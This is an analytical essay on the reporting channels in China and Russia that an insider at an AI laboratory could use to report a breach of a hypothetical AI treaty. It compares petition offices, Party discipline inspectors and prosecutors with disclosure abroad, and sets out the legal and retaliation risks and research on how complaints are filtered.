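# Domestic reporting channels in China and Russia as alternatives to disclosure abroad

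## What an insider can report, to whom, and at what risk

An engineer in a Chinese or Russian AI laboratory who learns that it is breaking an international agreement to limit advanced AI can stay silent, report the breach to an authority at home, or tell someone abroad. Such an agreement is still hypothetical. Researchers have drafted treaties, but neither state has joined one. People who learn of corruption, pollution, disease outbreaks or doping in sport already face the same choice, and both countries have long run offices that invite their reports.

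A domestic channel is an office of the insider's own state or ruling party that accepts reports of wrongdoing. Disclosure abroad means giving the same information to a foreign government, an international body or foreign media. Treaty inspectors would presumably prefer to hear from the insider directly, but the main obstacle to this is criminal law in China and Russia.

### The legal risk of disclosure abroad

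In China the central provision is Article 111 of the Criminal Law, which covers stealing, buying or unlawfully supplying state secrets or intelligence for an organisation or individual outside the country. The ordinary sentence is five to ten years in prison, rising to life in especially serious cases, according to the English text in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015). The article makes no exception for treaty bodies or newspapers. Because it covers "intelligence" as well as "state secrets", it seems to extend to material that nobody has formally classified. An email is enough to commit the offence, according to a judicial interpretation partly translated in the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used*. The commission's *Silencing Critics by Exploiting National Security and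 State Secrets Laws* names Article 111 as one of the two national security provisions that the authorities most often use against political dissent. Espionage under Article 110 carries at least ten years in ordinary cases, according to China Daily's later text of the code (2020), and accepting a task from an espionage organisation is enough to commit it. Chinese courts returned guilty verdicts in over 99.96% of cases in 2024, according to the UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2026).

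Russia's treason law, Article 275, covers giving state secrets to a foreign state or to an "international or foreign organization", including secrets that a citizen learned through work or study, according to the text in JURIST's *Russia opens unprecedented number of treason cases in 2023* (2023). Russia raised the maximum sentence from 20 years to life in April 2023. Nine months earlier it had added Article 275.1, which covers "confidential cooperation" with the same kinds of recipient. Mediazona's *Russia’s “treason‑lite” law* (2025) describes the newer offence as a lighter form of treason, with much shorter sentences and wording so vague that it is easier to violate.

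Convictions for treason and related crimes have multiplied in Russia. *Treason*, a chapter by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), reports about 360 convictions for treason, confidential cooperation and espionage in 2024 and 224 in the first half of 2025. Ivan Pavlov, a Russian lawyer whom the agency interviewed, counted 15 for treason alone in 2021 and said the last known acquittal in a treason case was in 1999. These totals are weak evidence of the risk to whistleblowers, because in 59% of the treason cases between February 2022 and December 2024 the charge was "siding with an enemy", which typically meant helping Ukraine, trying to join its army, or sabotage. For an AI engineer, the closer precedent is the prosecution of Russian scientists who worked on hypersonics, which Re: Russia describes as a "hunt for traitors".

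It has become harder for an engineer to leave China before speaking out. Since at least May 2026, leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). By late September, the authorities had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives, even for short trips, according to 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The rules require permission but do not ban all travel, and it is unclear whether they cover every restricted person's family.

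New border rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 also let the authorities bar citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) that people who commit crimes against national security while abroad can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. China's internet regulator responded that the rules do not target ordinary travellers. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

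An engineer who leaves China may still put family and friends there at risk. In August 2025, an activist who had already left the country remotely projected protest slogans onto a building in Chongqing, and police harassed the activist's family and friends, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026). This was open political protest, so it is only loosely comparable to a technical disclosure.

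At least one US agency has started asking for tips in Mandarin and Russian. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, FinCEN (2026), published a bulletin in September calling for information on Iran-related illicit finance, and on 26 October it added translations into those two languages and five others. It wants evidence of violations of US sanctions and of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, and people who supply it may qualify for awards. The announcement mentions neither AI nor any treaty. The only other bulletin FinCEN lists, from February, covers money laundering and sanctions violations connected with fraud, and has no listed translations. The programme would therefore help an AI engineer only if the laboratory's conduct broke one of these US financial laws. The engineer would also be supplying information to a foreign government, which is what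 Article 111 and Article 275.1 are aimed at.

### The offices at home

China has more domestic channels than Russia. Petition offices take complaints and requests by letter, visit, telephone or internet. The Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection and the National Supervisory Commission, which share staff, handle reports against officials and Party members, as do their local branches. The procuratorate, China's prosecution service, accepts reports of crimes and also supervises other legal bodies. Some regulators pay cash for tips, and a public line takes reports of AI violations. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) also lists telephone hotlines, government websites and mobile apps.

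In Russia, people can appeal to the president's office or complain to prosecutors. Ministries also run complaint pages, and Pan and Chen cite the regional sites of the police and the emergency ministry in Voronezh as examples. Russia has no general law protecting whistleblowers.

None of these offices is independent of the country's rulers. China is a party state, in which the ruling party directs the government, courts and prosecutors. Russia is an authoritarian state where no party has that role, but its prosecutors are hardly independent of the Kremlin. Neither country has the kind of independent regulator or court that whistleblower laws elsewhere rely on, so an engineer can reasonably expect less of a domestic channel there.

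### Four questions to put to a channel

1. Does the report reach someone able to act? Many offices can only collect and forward. China's propaganda departments, for instance, gather online complaints and report them upward, but Pan and Chen note that they have no power to check whether a complaint is true or to discipline anyone.

2. Is that person independent of the accused? This asks for independence from the laboratory, ministry or official in the complaint, which is possible even where independence from the state is not. The common way to fail is referral back, where an office passes the report to the body, or the level of government, that it complains about.

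3. Does the reporter's identity stay secret? With a real-name report the receiving office knows who wrote it. An anonymous report is safer on paper. In a laboratory where a dozen people know about a particular training run, though, the details that make a report credible may also identify its author.

4. Does anyone punish retaliation? Retaliation means harm done to a person because of a report, from dismissal to prosecution or violence. A rule against it is cheap to write, so the better evidence is a case in which a superior lost a job or went to prison for it.

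The risk of reporting depends partly on who receives the report. A complaint that is referred back usually reaches the people with the strongest motive to retaliate, often with the complainant's name on it. Even a senior official who has real power and acts on the report may leave the engineer unprotected from the employer.

### Why authoritarian leaders want complaints

Governments that imprison their critics also spend money on collecting complaints. Political scientists usually explain this as a response to a principal-agent problem. The leadership (the principal) delegates work to local officials (the agents) and mostly does not know what they have done. An official who has taken bribes or faked a result has good reason to hide it.

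Democracies get some of the missing information from elections, a free press and civic groups. A regime without these needs other sources. *Regularizing Rioting* (Lorentzen, 2013) uses a formal model and the Chinese case to argue that such a regime can learn about local officials by tolerating small protests over narrowly economic grievances. Complaint offices can supply similar information without protests. Dimitrov's *What the Party Wanted to Know* studies citizens' complaints in communist Bulgaria as a "barometer of public opinion" for the Party. Such evidence is hard to get because autocracies hide how they inform themselves. Dimitrov's wider research drew on archives and nearly 100 interviews in six countries, according to an interview published by the National Committee on United States–China Relations (NCUSCR). China's leaders also have their own restricted news media, which Dimitrov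 describes in *Eyes Only* (2025).

Pan and Chen argue that inspectors and secret police are not enough because officials can strike deals with them, whereas an ordinary citizen has little to gain from protecting a corrupt official. On their account, every official between the top and the bottom wants to learn about misconduct below, which might end in a scandal, but also wants to hide misconduct from the superiors who decide on promotions.

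The authorities seem to genuinely want complaints. Cheng, Chen and Liang (2024) examined 238,835 citizen claims made online in China and concluded that the authorities take complaints seriously even when they pose no direct threat of unrest. They also have a practical reason to do so, because a government that ignored or punished everyone who complained would soon stop receiving complaints and lose the information they contain.

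Local officials may not pass complaints up to higher levels of government. Pan and Chen studied leaked emails from the propaganda department of one Chinese prefecture, the tier of government between province and county. The emails included 643 monitoring reports covering 3,423 online complaints from 2012 to 2014, so they could compare what the department sent to the province with what it kept within the prefecture. The department was less likely to send up complaints that accused the prefecture government of embezzlement, graft or violence than complaints about schools or pollution. It also tended to hold back accusations against counties whose officials had workplace or birthplace ties to the prefecture's leaders, but was more likely to send up accusations against counties without such ties.

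The prefecture's Party leaders decide whether the head of the local propaganda department gets promoted, and the department reports only to the next level up, so the province sees what the prefecture chooses to send. Leaving complaints out is also safer than lying, because every complaint in the report is real and a superior who later finds a gap will struggle to prove bad faith.

The study covers one prefecture, and most of the emails date from 2014. The central government has since put more effort into collecting complaints directly, partly because it knows that officials filter them before passing them up. But citizens had posted the complaints in the study online, mostly on websites that the prefecture could not censor. A confidential report from an AI laboratory might exist only in the files of the office that received it, which would make it easier to bury.

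### Hidden and ordered violations

All of this concerns misconduct that the leadership does not know about, which is an important limitation for a treaty. A hidden violation is a breach that a company or local office conceals from the national leadership, as when a laboratory trains a model above an agreed limit and sends false records to the capital. An ordered violation is one that the national leadership has ordered or knowingly allows. The training run and the engineer's evidence could be identical in both cases.

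The leadership has some reason to listen to a report of a violation that was hidden from it, because its agents have deceived it and other treaty members may hold it responsible. The strength of that reason depends on how much the leadership wants the treaty kept, and on whether lower officials believe that it does. Pan and Chen looked at internal promotion criteria from several Chinese provinces. In one example, economic development as a whole carried 100 out of 350 points, and the largest single item was clean government, at 30. If compliance with an AI treaty earned no points and a successful laboratory brought growth, a provincial official would have little to gain by passing the engineer's report to Beijing.

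If the leadership ordered the violation, the principal-agent account gives it no reason to welcome a report. It already knows about the breach and would learn only that the engineer knows too. The four questions no longer have separate answers, because the people able to act are the accused, and the people who would have to punish retaliation have a motive to retaliate. Only disclosure abroad could alert the other treaty members to such a breach, and the state would have its strongest motive to prosecute in this case.

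The engineer will often be unable to tell whether the leadership ordered the breach or doesn't know about it. From inside a laboratory, an instruction from a ministry may look the same as one that a director invented. Pan and Chen point out that a superior who lacks the means to monitor subordinates may leave the weak monitoring in place, suspect that something is wrong, and plead innocence if a scandal breaks. A national leadership could treat an inconvenient treaty in the same way. A report that reached the leadership would end that ignorance. If the leadership then let the breach continue, a hidden violation would have become an ordered one, and the engineer's name might already be on file.

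## China's petition system

The petition system, or xinfang ("letters and visits"), is the most general of China's domestic channels. Its offices take almost any grievance, from a gap in a pension record to an accusation of bribery. The current rules, the *Regulations on Petition Work* (2022), took effect on 1 May 2022. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued them jointly, whereas the State Council alone issued the earlier *Regulations on Letters and Visits* (2005). The new rules cover Party bodies, courts, procuratorates and state-owned enterprises as well as government offices. They do not cover private companies, so an engineer at a private AI laboratory would have to petition a public body with some authority over the laboratory.

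### How a petition travels

Suppose the engineer works in a provincial city and wants to report that the laboratory has hidden a training run from the national leadership. The petition should generally be in writing and give the petitioner's name, address, request, facts and reasons, so it is a real-name report by default. The regulations do not ban anonymous petitions, but an office need not send a written reply when the petitioner's name or address is unclear, so an anonymous engineer might never find out where the report went.

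Visits have tighter rules. A visitor must go to the reception point of the body with power to decide the matter, or of the body one level above it, and a group can send at most five representatives. If a city body has that power, the engineer can go to the city or provincial reception point but not to one in Beijing. The national petition bureau's rules for receiving visitors (2022) follow the same level-by-level principle. They also make the bureau responsible for informing local authorities about visits, so a trip to Beijing would not keep the complaint from officials at home.

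The petition office registers the complaint and has 15 days to pass it on. Some provinces require faster processing. In Yunnan, the provincial bureau's rules for online petitions require staff to register a petition on the day it arrives and check whether the same person has raised the same matter before.

A petition office cannot itself decide most complaints. It can forward a complaint, demand a report on the outcome, chase a slow agency and recommend that someone discipline the officials responsible. The decision belongs to whichever body has authority over the matter. These are the time limits for an ordinary claim:

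| Step | Who takes it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Register the petition and forward it | Petition office | 15 days |
| Tell the petitioner in writing how the case will proceed | Body with authority over the matter | 15 days |
| Investigate and issue a written opinion | The same body | 60 days, plus up to 30 in complex cases |
| Ask for a review | Petitioner | 30 days |
| Review the opinion | Body one level up | 30 days |
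| Ask for a final review | Petitioner | 30 days |
| Review the case for the last time | Body one level above the first reviewer | 30 days, not counting any hearing |

A claim that took the full time allowed at every stage would last 240 days. After that, petition offices no longer accept a complaint on the same facts and grounds. A higher body will also refuse a complaint that a lower body is still handling within its time limit.

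The engineer would probably not get these guarantees. The regulations separate suggestions, accusations and personal claims, and the 60-day limit and the two reviews apply only to personal claims that no other legal procedure covers. Appeals and claims make up the largest share of petitions, according to Qian Xiaochen, who heads the case-filing division of the Supreme People's Court and was quoted in the court's account of a training course for volunteers (2026). A report about a laboratory would more likely count as an accusation, which goes to the discipline inspectors or another competent body under separate rules. It could also count as a request to investigate an illegal act, which the responsible agency must handle "according to law". The petition regulations set no deadline for deciding accusations or these requests.

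The petition rules include a fast route upwards. A local petition office that receives a major, urgent matter must report it to the office above and to the national bureau at the same time. Officials who conceal, falsify or delay such a report can face punishment. Evidence of a secret training run ought to qualify if the leadership takes the treaty seriously. But local staff decide what is major and urgent, and the rule covers matters that may have an effect on society, which seems to fit public protests better than technical evidence.

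### Referral back

A complaint about a lower office normally goes down to the level where the problem arose. The regulations call this local management and assign responsibility to whoever is in charge of the matter. This makes sense for many claims because, for example, the office that holds a faulty pension file can also correct it.

The same principle can put an agency in charge of complaints about itself. Zhengzhou's housing expropriation office stated in its 2015 petition-handling rules that it would accept complaints about the official conduct of its own sections and staff. Those rules applied the older regulations, but the 2022 regulations do not clearly rule out the arrangement.

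Sometimes the higher office only forwards the complaint. In June 2024 a complainant identified only as Wang mailed the Guangzhou city police a complaint about misuse of personal information. Wang had been reporting companies since May, nearly 20 of them by Wang's count, and had not received a single receipt. When Wang asked the city government to make the police act, the police cited the petition regulations and answered that they had done their duty by lawfully forwarding the complaint. The city government rejected Wang's request that year. Wang was complaining about companies rather than the police, so an engineer complaining to a city agency about a local laboratory would be in much the same position.

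Two rules limit the referral of petitions back to the officials involved. Staff with a direct interest in a petition or petitioner must recuse themselves, and nobody may pass an accusation, or information about it, to the person or unit accused. The second rule is valuable but narrow, because it does not clearly stop a provincial office from sending a complaint about a city bureau to the city government, which supervises the bureau and may have ordered the conduct in question.

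Agencies also pass petitions to other agencies at the same level. In Zunyi, Guizhou province, residents of one county lost forest land to a wind power project that involved a second county, and their compensation claim stalled as it passed between offices. People's Daily (2026), the Party's newspaper, reported that the leaders of both counties eventually took joint charge of the case and paid in full. Under the regulations, when two bodies disagree over which must accept a petition, their common superior decides.

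### Protection for petitioners and limits on them

Article 18 of the regulations bans any organisation or individual from retaliating against a petitioner. *Handling of petitions, complaints standardized* (Yang, 2022), China Daily's English account of the regulations, opens with this ban. Article 46 sets the penalties for retaliation and for leaks to the accused. The offender's superior body first orders a correction. Those directly responsible face discipline if the consequences were serious, and prosecution if they committed a crime.

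The office above the offender enforces the ban on retaliation, and it may share the blame for whatever the petitioner exposed. The regulations offer the petitioner no compensation and no right to get a job back, and they create no outside body to hear complaints of retaliation. The ban in Article 18 applies to everyone, but the penalties in Article 46 seem to cover only the bodies that handle petitions and their staff. A private laboratory that dismissed the engineer would violate Article 18 but might not face a penalty under Article 46. Other Chinese laws might fill this gap.

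The duties of petitioners come with penalties too. They may not:

- gather illegally around offices, block traffic or stop official cars;
- carry dangerous objects, or insult, threaten or hit staff;
- stay on in a reception hall, or leave behind someone who cannot live without care;
- incite others to petition, link up with them or direct them from behind the scenes;
- otherwise disturb public order or endanger state or public security.

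Staff are to dissuade, criticise or "educate" anyone who breaks these rules and any petitioner who visits the wrong level of government. Police can punish serious disruption, including persistent petitioning that they judge disorderly, and serious cases can lead to prosecution. Inventing facts or framing someone can also lead to prosecution. An honest mistake is not listed as an offence, but an engineer who could not copy the laboratory's records would have trouble proving that a mistake was honest.

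The ban on linking up with others matters because a complaint from three engineers is more credible than one from a single engineer, and harder to dismiss quietly. The regulations allow a joint petition, but an engineer who asked colleagues to co-sign one could look like an organiser.

### Why local officials intercept petitioners

In *Xinfang* (2006), Carl Minzner, an American scholar of Chinese law, wrote that superiors judged local officials partly by how many people from their area petitioned at higher levels. Large groups and trips to Beijing counted heavily. Officials could lower the number by settling grievances, but it was often easier to stop petitioners on the way.

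Local governments sent staff or hired men to Beijing to find petitioners and take them home. Some held them first in "black jails", informal detention sites with no basis in Chinese law. Human Rights Watch investigated these sites in Beijing and other cities in April and May 2009 and interviewed 38 former detainees for its November report, *An Alleyway in Hell*. The interviewees described men seizing them in the street, taking their phones and identity papers, and holding them for days or months in places such as state-owned hotels, nursing homes and psychiatric hospitals. Some reported beatings, threats and a lack of food, sleep or medical care. Human Rights Watch also reported that local governments paid the operators 150 to 300 yuan (then about $22 to $44) per detainee per day. The Chinese Foreign Ministry denied that black jails existed.

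Interviews with 38 people found by a rights group cannot show how common the practice was, but the daily fee suggests a regular service with a known price. Petitioners had also faced reprisals before 2009. In *National Authorities Take Incremental Steps Toward Reform of Petitioning System* (2005), the US commission on China (CECC) noted reprisals and government sweeps of petitioners' camps in Beijing, and thought the 2005 revision of the rules changed little of substance.

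Some local officials paid to have their petition counts changed. The University of Hong Kong glossary *State Bureau for Letters and Calls 國家信訪局* quotes an April 2017 report in Apple Daily, a Hong Kong newspaper strongly critical of Beijing, that officials at the national petition bureau took money from local officials and in return altered the petition database, left visits unreported, assigned cases to a different locality or recorded group visits as individual ones. The glossary also cites a Reuters story from the same week about corruption at the top of the petition system. The payments are good evidence that local officials had an incentive to keep their numbers down.

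The 2022 regulations keep a milder form of the pressure on local officials to stop petitions from reaching higher levels. Governments must assess petition work every year, and the results are an important reference in evaluating leading officials. The stated standard is now lawful, timely and local resolution of problems, but the regulations also repeat an older slogan about keeping small matters in the village, big matters in the township and conflicts away from higher levels. Officials can face discipline for letting a large group petition or bad publicity escalate. A county leader could reasonably conclude that a petitioner who reaches the province still reflects badly on the county. Politics in the capital add to the pressure. Beijing's petition office (北京市信访办) listed "petition security" for major events among its tasks in its work summary for 2022.

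### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Rights monitors were still reporting black jails at the end of 2025. Recent accounts of individual petitioners are harder to assess. Amnesty International has listed petitioners among the people China punishes for seeking justice, but its statement was about repression in general and described no petitioner's case.

Complaints from people in custody are better documented. For *Swept Under the Rug* (2026), the Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders (CHRD) examined more than 200 cases of torture in detention between 2016 and 2025. It found that the authorities typically refused to investigate allegations by prisoners of conscience, and that complaining sometimes led to further punishment. The state was already hostile to these prisoners, so their experience probably overstates the danger to an engineer with a clean record. The engineer could expect treatment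 closer to theirs if the leadership had ordered the violation and regarded the report as hostile.

Yang Shunmin, a former police officer in Rui'an, Zhejiang province, did not rely on official channels. Beginning in 2021, Yang posted videos on Chinese social media accusing officials in local legal departments of abusing their power. By 2024 the videos averaged 20,000 views. Police detained Yang on 18 April 2025, saying the videos had a negative social impact, and a court in Wenzhou sentenced Yang that December to two and a half years for "picking quarrels", according to CHRD's *China jails three for “picking quarrels” in ongoing assault on free expression*. Yang appealed. Because Yang made the accusations publicly, the case is weak evidence about the risk of a confidential petition, but it does show that an engineer whose petition failed could not safely turn to the Chinese public instead.

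### How local officials respond to pressure

Local officials' fear of higher levels of government can also help a complainant. Chen, Pan and Xu tested this in a field experiment on 2,103 Chinese county governments (*Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, 2016). They posted requests on the counties' websites from a citizen in hardship seeking help to get a basic welfare payment, and varied the wording at random. One version contained only the request. Each of the other three added one claim, that the writer might join collective action, might complain to a higher level of government, or was a loyal, long-standing Party member.

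About a third of the counties answered the plain request. Either threat raised the response rate by between six and ten percentage points, while the claim of Party loyalty had no clear effect. Counties threatened with collective action were also more likely to answer in public.

Random assignment across this many counties is strong evidence that the threats caused the extra replies. But the experiment measured only replies, which can be polite and useless. Giving welfare advice takes a county little effort and carries almost no risk. An accusation against a laboratory that the county has courted for years would seriously harm the county's interests, and the same fear of superiors could lead officials to stop the engineer from reaching the province. The writers in the experiment were also fictitious, so it could not test whether officials would visit real ones at home to intimidate them.

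The prefecture that Pan and Chen studied tended to keep accusations of this kind from the province. Petitions are stored in a government database, and the bribes at the national bureau show that officials have been willing to tamper with it. A petitioner can look up the progress of their own case, which offers some check on officials, but only in that case.

Together, the two studies suggest that the engineer's leverage comes from access to higher authorities, and that local officials have the most reason to block that access when the accusation is serious.

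### What petitions achieve

In a widely quoted 2004 survey of petitioners in Beijing, the Chinese scholar Yu Jianrong found that about 0.2% had solved their problem by petitioning. This figure understates how often petitioning works, because the sample was skewed toward people who had not succeeded. People who got what they wanted from the county had no reason to travel to Beijing, and those who succeeded in Beijing had mostly gone home.

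Minzner's *Xinfang* explains why some petitions work. It treats petitioning as a tool of government as well as a substitute for courts. Leaders use it to learn about problems at lower levels and to settle individual cases without being tied to legal procedure. Petition offices mostly pass paperwork along. A case progresses when a powerful leader takes a personal interest and instructs an agency to deal with it. Chinese courts, which depend on the same local leaders, often cannot do as much.

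This also explains some of the disorder. Petitioners have good reason to gather in large groups, return repeatedly and travel to the capital, because leaders notice when they do. Officials whose careers suffer as a result have reason to pay off the loudest petitioners or lock them up. Minzner argues that the system both rewards and punishes escalation, and that it weakens the courts because people learn that a leader's attention is more useful than a court judgment.

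The cases that People's Daily chose to publish in October 2026 fit this account fairly well. In Puyang, Henan, 223 households had lived for nearly 30 years in flats without title deeds. The land was still mortgaged for a loan of 1.6 million yuan to a company that had lost its business licence in 2001, and the debt had changed hands without the mortgage being transferred. A joint conference of local agencies arranged for the owners to raise 100,000 yuan to clear the remaining principal, transferred the mortgage to the current creditor and then had it released. In Shandong, a group of retired workers recovered more than 600,000 yuan in insurance contributions that they had paid on behalf of a collapsing employer. The local petition office thought a lawsuit would have been pointless because the company had no assets to seize, and a city leader took charge of the case.

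Both groups got something real that a court probably would not have given them. But the newspaper chose successful cases, and no official seems to have had much to lose from either settlement. People's Daily also reported that 122 city and county leaders in Hunan held more than 1,640 reception sessions and met over 5,600 petitioners during the campaign. That is about 46 petitioners per leader, but the figures don't show how many got a result. An engineer might still find these sessions attractive because they allow petitioners to bypass the clerks and meet someone with power. In one district of Changsha, the head of the local discipline inspectors met petitioners. But local governments advertise the sessions in advance, and anyone can see who comes.

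### Reforms since 2013

Beijing has tried to fix some of the incentives. In 2013 the national bureau stopped ranking provinces by the number of petitioners who went to higher levels. That year the central authorities also separated lawsuits from petitions, sending disputes that belong in court back to the legal system. At a briefing on later rules for sorting petitions, Zhang Enxi, then deputy head of the bureau, said the petition channel had been overloaded while other legal remedies went underused. The bureau also expanded online petitioning, which lets people file without making a journey on which interceptors could stop them.

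Sorting petitions helps people whose claims belong in an established legal process. It helps less with accusations, because the alternatives are also under Party leadership. According to China Daily, the Justice Ministry and the national bureau have since promoted mediation in petition work. Mediation can settle a dispute over money, but it has no obvious use when a laboratory has broken a limit it had no right to negotiate.

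Evidence on the overall effect of the reforms is poor. Zhejiang, which calls itself a pioneer in putting petition work on a legal footing, reported "five declines" in petitioning in August 2026, but Zhejiang Daily's account did not name the five measures or give any figures. A decline could mean that officials had solved more problems, discouraged more people from complaining, or recorded fewer complaints. Legal Daily reported that the province's police chief presided over the meeting where Zhejiang reviewed this work, and that its top Party official for law and security gave the main speech.

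The speech also called on officials to carry out new national measures on how offices register visitors. At the Supreme People's Court's training course the same month, a former senior member of the court's judicial committee asked volunteers to record cases where an office should have accepted a petition but did not. The 2022 regulations already require offices to register every petition they receive, so both requests suggest that some offices still do not.

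## Reporting to the Communist Party's discipline inspectors and to Chinese prosecutors

A petition office that receives an accusation against an official should pass it to the discipline inspectors, but people can also report to the inspectors directly. The inspectors accept reports by telephone at 12388, on a website also called 12388, by letter, in person, and through WeChat or a mobile app.

Unlike a petition office, the inspectors can respond to an accusation by opening a case, expelling a Party member or holding a suspect in a form of detention called liuzhi. The rights group Safeguard Defenders, quoted in CECC's *China Monitor #4* (2026), describes liuzhi as detention for up to six months, at secret locations and without any legal remedy. Inspectors detained 47,000 people this way in 2025, according to the January 2026 work report by Li Xi, who heads the CCDI.

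The main rules for people who report wrongdoing are the *Rules on Handling Reports and Accusations* (2020), which the Party's General Office issued for the inspectors. According to a Chinese university's study notes on the new rules, the inspectors had until then worked mainly from 1993 regulations.

### What the inspectors accept

The inspectors investigate people and Party organisations. Anyone may accuse a Party member of breaking Party discipline, or a public official of offences such as bribery, abuse of power or neglect of duty. A breach of an AI treaty is not among the listed offences, so the engineer would have to present it as somebody's misconduct. An official who knowingly approved a laboratory's falsified records would be a plausible target.

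In a state-owned company or public university, the inspectors probably have authority over the laboratory's managers. In a private company, they can discipline a director who is a Party member, but they have much less power over one who neither belongs to the Party nor holds public office.

The inspectors refuse matters that belong in court or with another agency, and reports that name an offence without giving any substance. They might therefore refuse some technical disclosures. The science ministry's rules on research violations cover companies, universities and institutes that falsify information during inspections and evaluations or shield staff who break the rules, so the inspectors might decide that a false training record belongs with the science authorities. Those authorities can delegate the investigation to the body that manages the research programme, which may itself want the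 project to look successful.

### Real-name and anonymous reports

A report counts as real-name if it gives the true name of its author or the author's organisation, along with contact details such as a telephone number. Staff may call or meet the author to check. The 2020 rules encourage real-name reports, which inspectors are to handle first.

Someone who reports under their real name should hear within 15 working days whether the office has accepted the report. Once the case is closed, the department that handled it has another 15 working days to explain the result. It must record and respond to any objection, and check any new evidence. But there is no general deadline for finishing the case, so the engineer could get a prompt acknowledgement and then wait a very long time.

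Inspectors must also accept anonymous reports that fall within their remit, but they don't have to reply to the author. Staff may not check the handwriting or IP address of an anonymous report on their own initiative. An engineer can lose this protection if staff suspect a false accusation or similar offence, need to identify the author, and get approval for the check from a commission at city level or above.

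Real-name reports also help the inspectors in practical ways, since inspectors can ask the engineer what a log file means or which colleague could confirm that a training run took place. An anonymous author would have to anticipate these questions in the original report.

### Who handles a report

The rank of the accused usually determines which office receives the case. A commission accepts accusations against officials managed by the Party committee at its own level, and against Party committees one level below. The CCDI accepts those against members of the Central Committee, other centrally managed officials and provincial Party committees.

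If an engineer accuses a city's Party committee of helping a laboratory hide a training run, the provincial inspectors should take the accusation, which keeps it away from the city. But if the engineer accuses only the head of a city science bureau, the city's own inspectors will normally handle it. The city Party committee manages that official and may have wanted the laboratory to succeed.

An office that receives an accusation meant for a higher level must send it to the next level up within five working days. Its reception staff must take the accusation straight to the head of the office, and they may not copy it, tell anyone else about it, or enter it in the inspectors' shared database. If the accusation is against the head of the office, they must send it directly to a higher level. These safeguards are better than those in the petition regulations, and they deal with the most obvious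 form of referral back.

Reporting works less well when the accusation is sent down to a lower office. A central or provincial office must forward any accusation that falls under a lower office's authority, and the lower office has five working days to accept it or pass it on. The higher office can attach a formal instruction to investigate on several grounds, including that the accusation concerns a clear violation in carrying out the central leadership's decisions. The lower office then generally has three months to finish and report back, which may be extended by three more. Without that instruction, the engineer who made the report would have little assurance that a higher office was following the case.

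Universities have their own discipline offices, and one at a medical school in Shanghai (医学院纪检监察机构) has published its procedure. It registers reports within its remit in five working days and gives staff 15 working days to check by interview or telephone whether a signed report is genuine. An engineer in a university laboratory might therefore have to confirm the accusation to someone employed by the same university.

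After a new accusation is registered, reception staff pass it to a supervision department, which can investigate it, shelve it or close it. The department can also talk to the accused or ask for a written explanation. Inspectors use this option widely for problems that seem minor or hard to verify. It is fair to the accused, but it reveals that somebody has complained. A laboratory director who had to explain a particular training run could probably guess which few people might have reported it.

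### Secrecy, retaliation and false accusation

The 2020 rules require inspectors to keep the reporter's identity and the content of the report secret. As under the petition regulations, staff may not pass either to the accused, and they must withdraw from any case in which they have an interest. They must also investigate without exposing the reporter. An inspector who leaks a report, hides it or helps someone retaliate faces discipline, and prosecution if the conduct is criminal.

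People who file reports can request protection if their safety or property, or that of close relatives, is threatened. The inspectors must then provide it promptly and may ask other agencies for help. The rules do not specify what protection involves, and they contain little about careers. An accused person who retaliates by harming someone's safety, property or reputation faces "serious" treatment. That wording less clearly covers denying someone a promotion or moving them off a project, which are probably the easiest forms of retaliation for a laboratory to use.

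A report counts as a false accusation only if the complainant invented facts or forged material in order to damage somebody's political standing or reputation or get them punished. A Party committee or discipline office at city level or above must approve any such finding. Inspectors treat honest mistakes separately and may "educate" the complainant. The rules as written therefore give the engineer a reasonable defence if the evidence turns out to be incomplete.

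But the people who judge intent may have a stake in the answer. Penalties are heavier for someone who persists with a false accusation after an investigation has reached a clear conclusion, so if local inspectors wrongly cleared the laboratory, the engineer would take a greater risk by reporting it again. A 2026 notice on changes of local leadership tells inspectors to give priority to genuine reports of misconduct during those changes, but it also calls for a crackdown on "malicious reporting", which sounds broader than false accusation.

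Inspectors sometimes punish their own staff. In the first half of 2026 they received about 15,500 reports or leads concerning discipline officials, opened cases against 1,685 officials and punished 1,535, according to 新京报's *全国纪检监察机关上半年接收涉纪检监察干部问题线索或反映1.55万余件次* (2026). This suggests that inspectors can lose their jobs. But the totals do not separate leaks about people who filed reports from bribery or other misconduct, so they are weak evidence that anyone protects those people.

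### How many reports inspectors receive

Discipline inspectors received 3.144 million petitions and reports between January and September 2025, according to 宋's *今年前九个月 全国纪检监察机关共接收信访举报314.4万件次* (2025). Of these, 996,000 were accusations. The rest included appeals, suggestions and matters outside the inspectors' remit. 党建网's *中央纪委国家监委通报2026年1至9月全国纪检监察机关监督检查审查调查情况* (2026) gives the figures for the same months of 2026.

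| | January–September 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All petitions and reports | 3,144,000 | 3,506,000 |
| Accusations among them | 996,000 | 847,000 |
| Leads handled | 1,976,000 | 2,149,000 |
| Cases opened | 789,000 | 800,000 |
| People punished | 677,000 | 680,000 |

The total rose by about 12% while accusations fell by about 15%. The lower rate of accusations was already visible by midyear, when 新华网's *2026年上半年全国纪检监察机关立案53.8万件* (2026) reported 562,000 out of 2.188 million. Accusations may have fallen because officials behaved better or because people became more reluctant to accuse them. Another possible reason is a drop in repeat reports, which Li Xi's report made a task for 2026. The statistics count each submission, so a person who stopped sending the same letter every month would lower the total without changing the number of reporters.

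Dividing 800,000 cases by 847,000 accusations would wrongly suggest that nearly every report succeeds. Inspectors handled more than twice as many leads as they received accusations, so many leads must have come from other sources, such as audits, inspection tours, police work and confessions. A single case can also follow from several reports, and some cases opened in 2026 presumably began with reports from earlier years.

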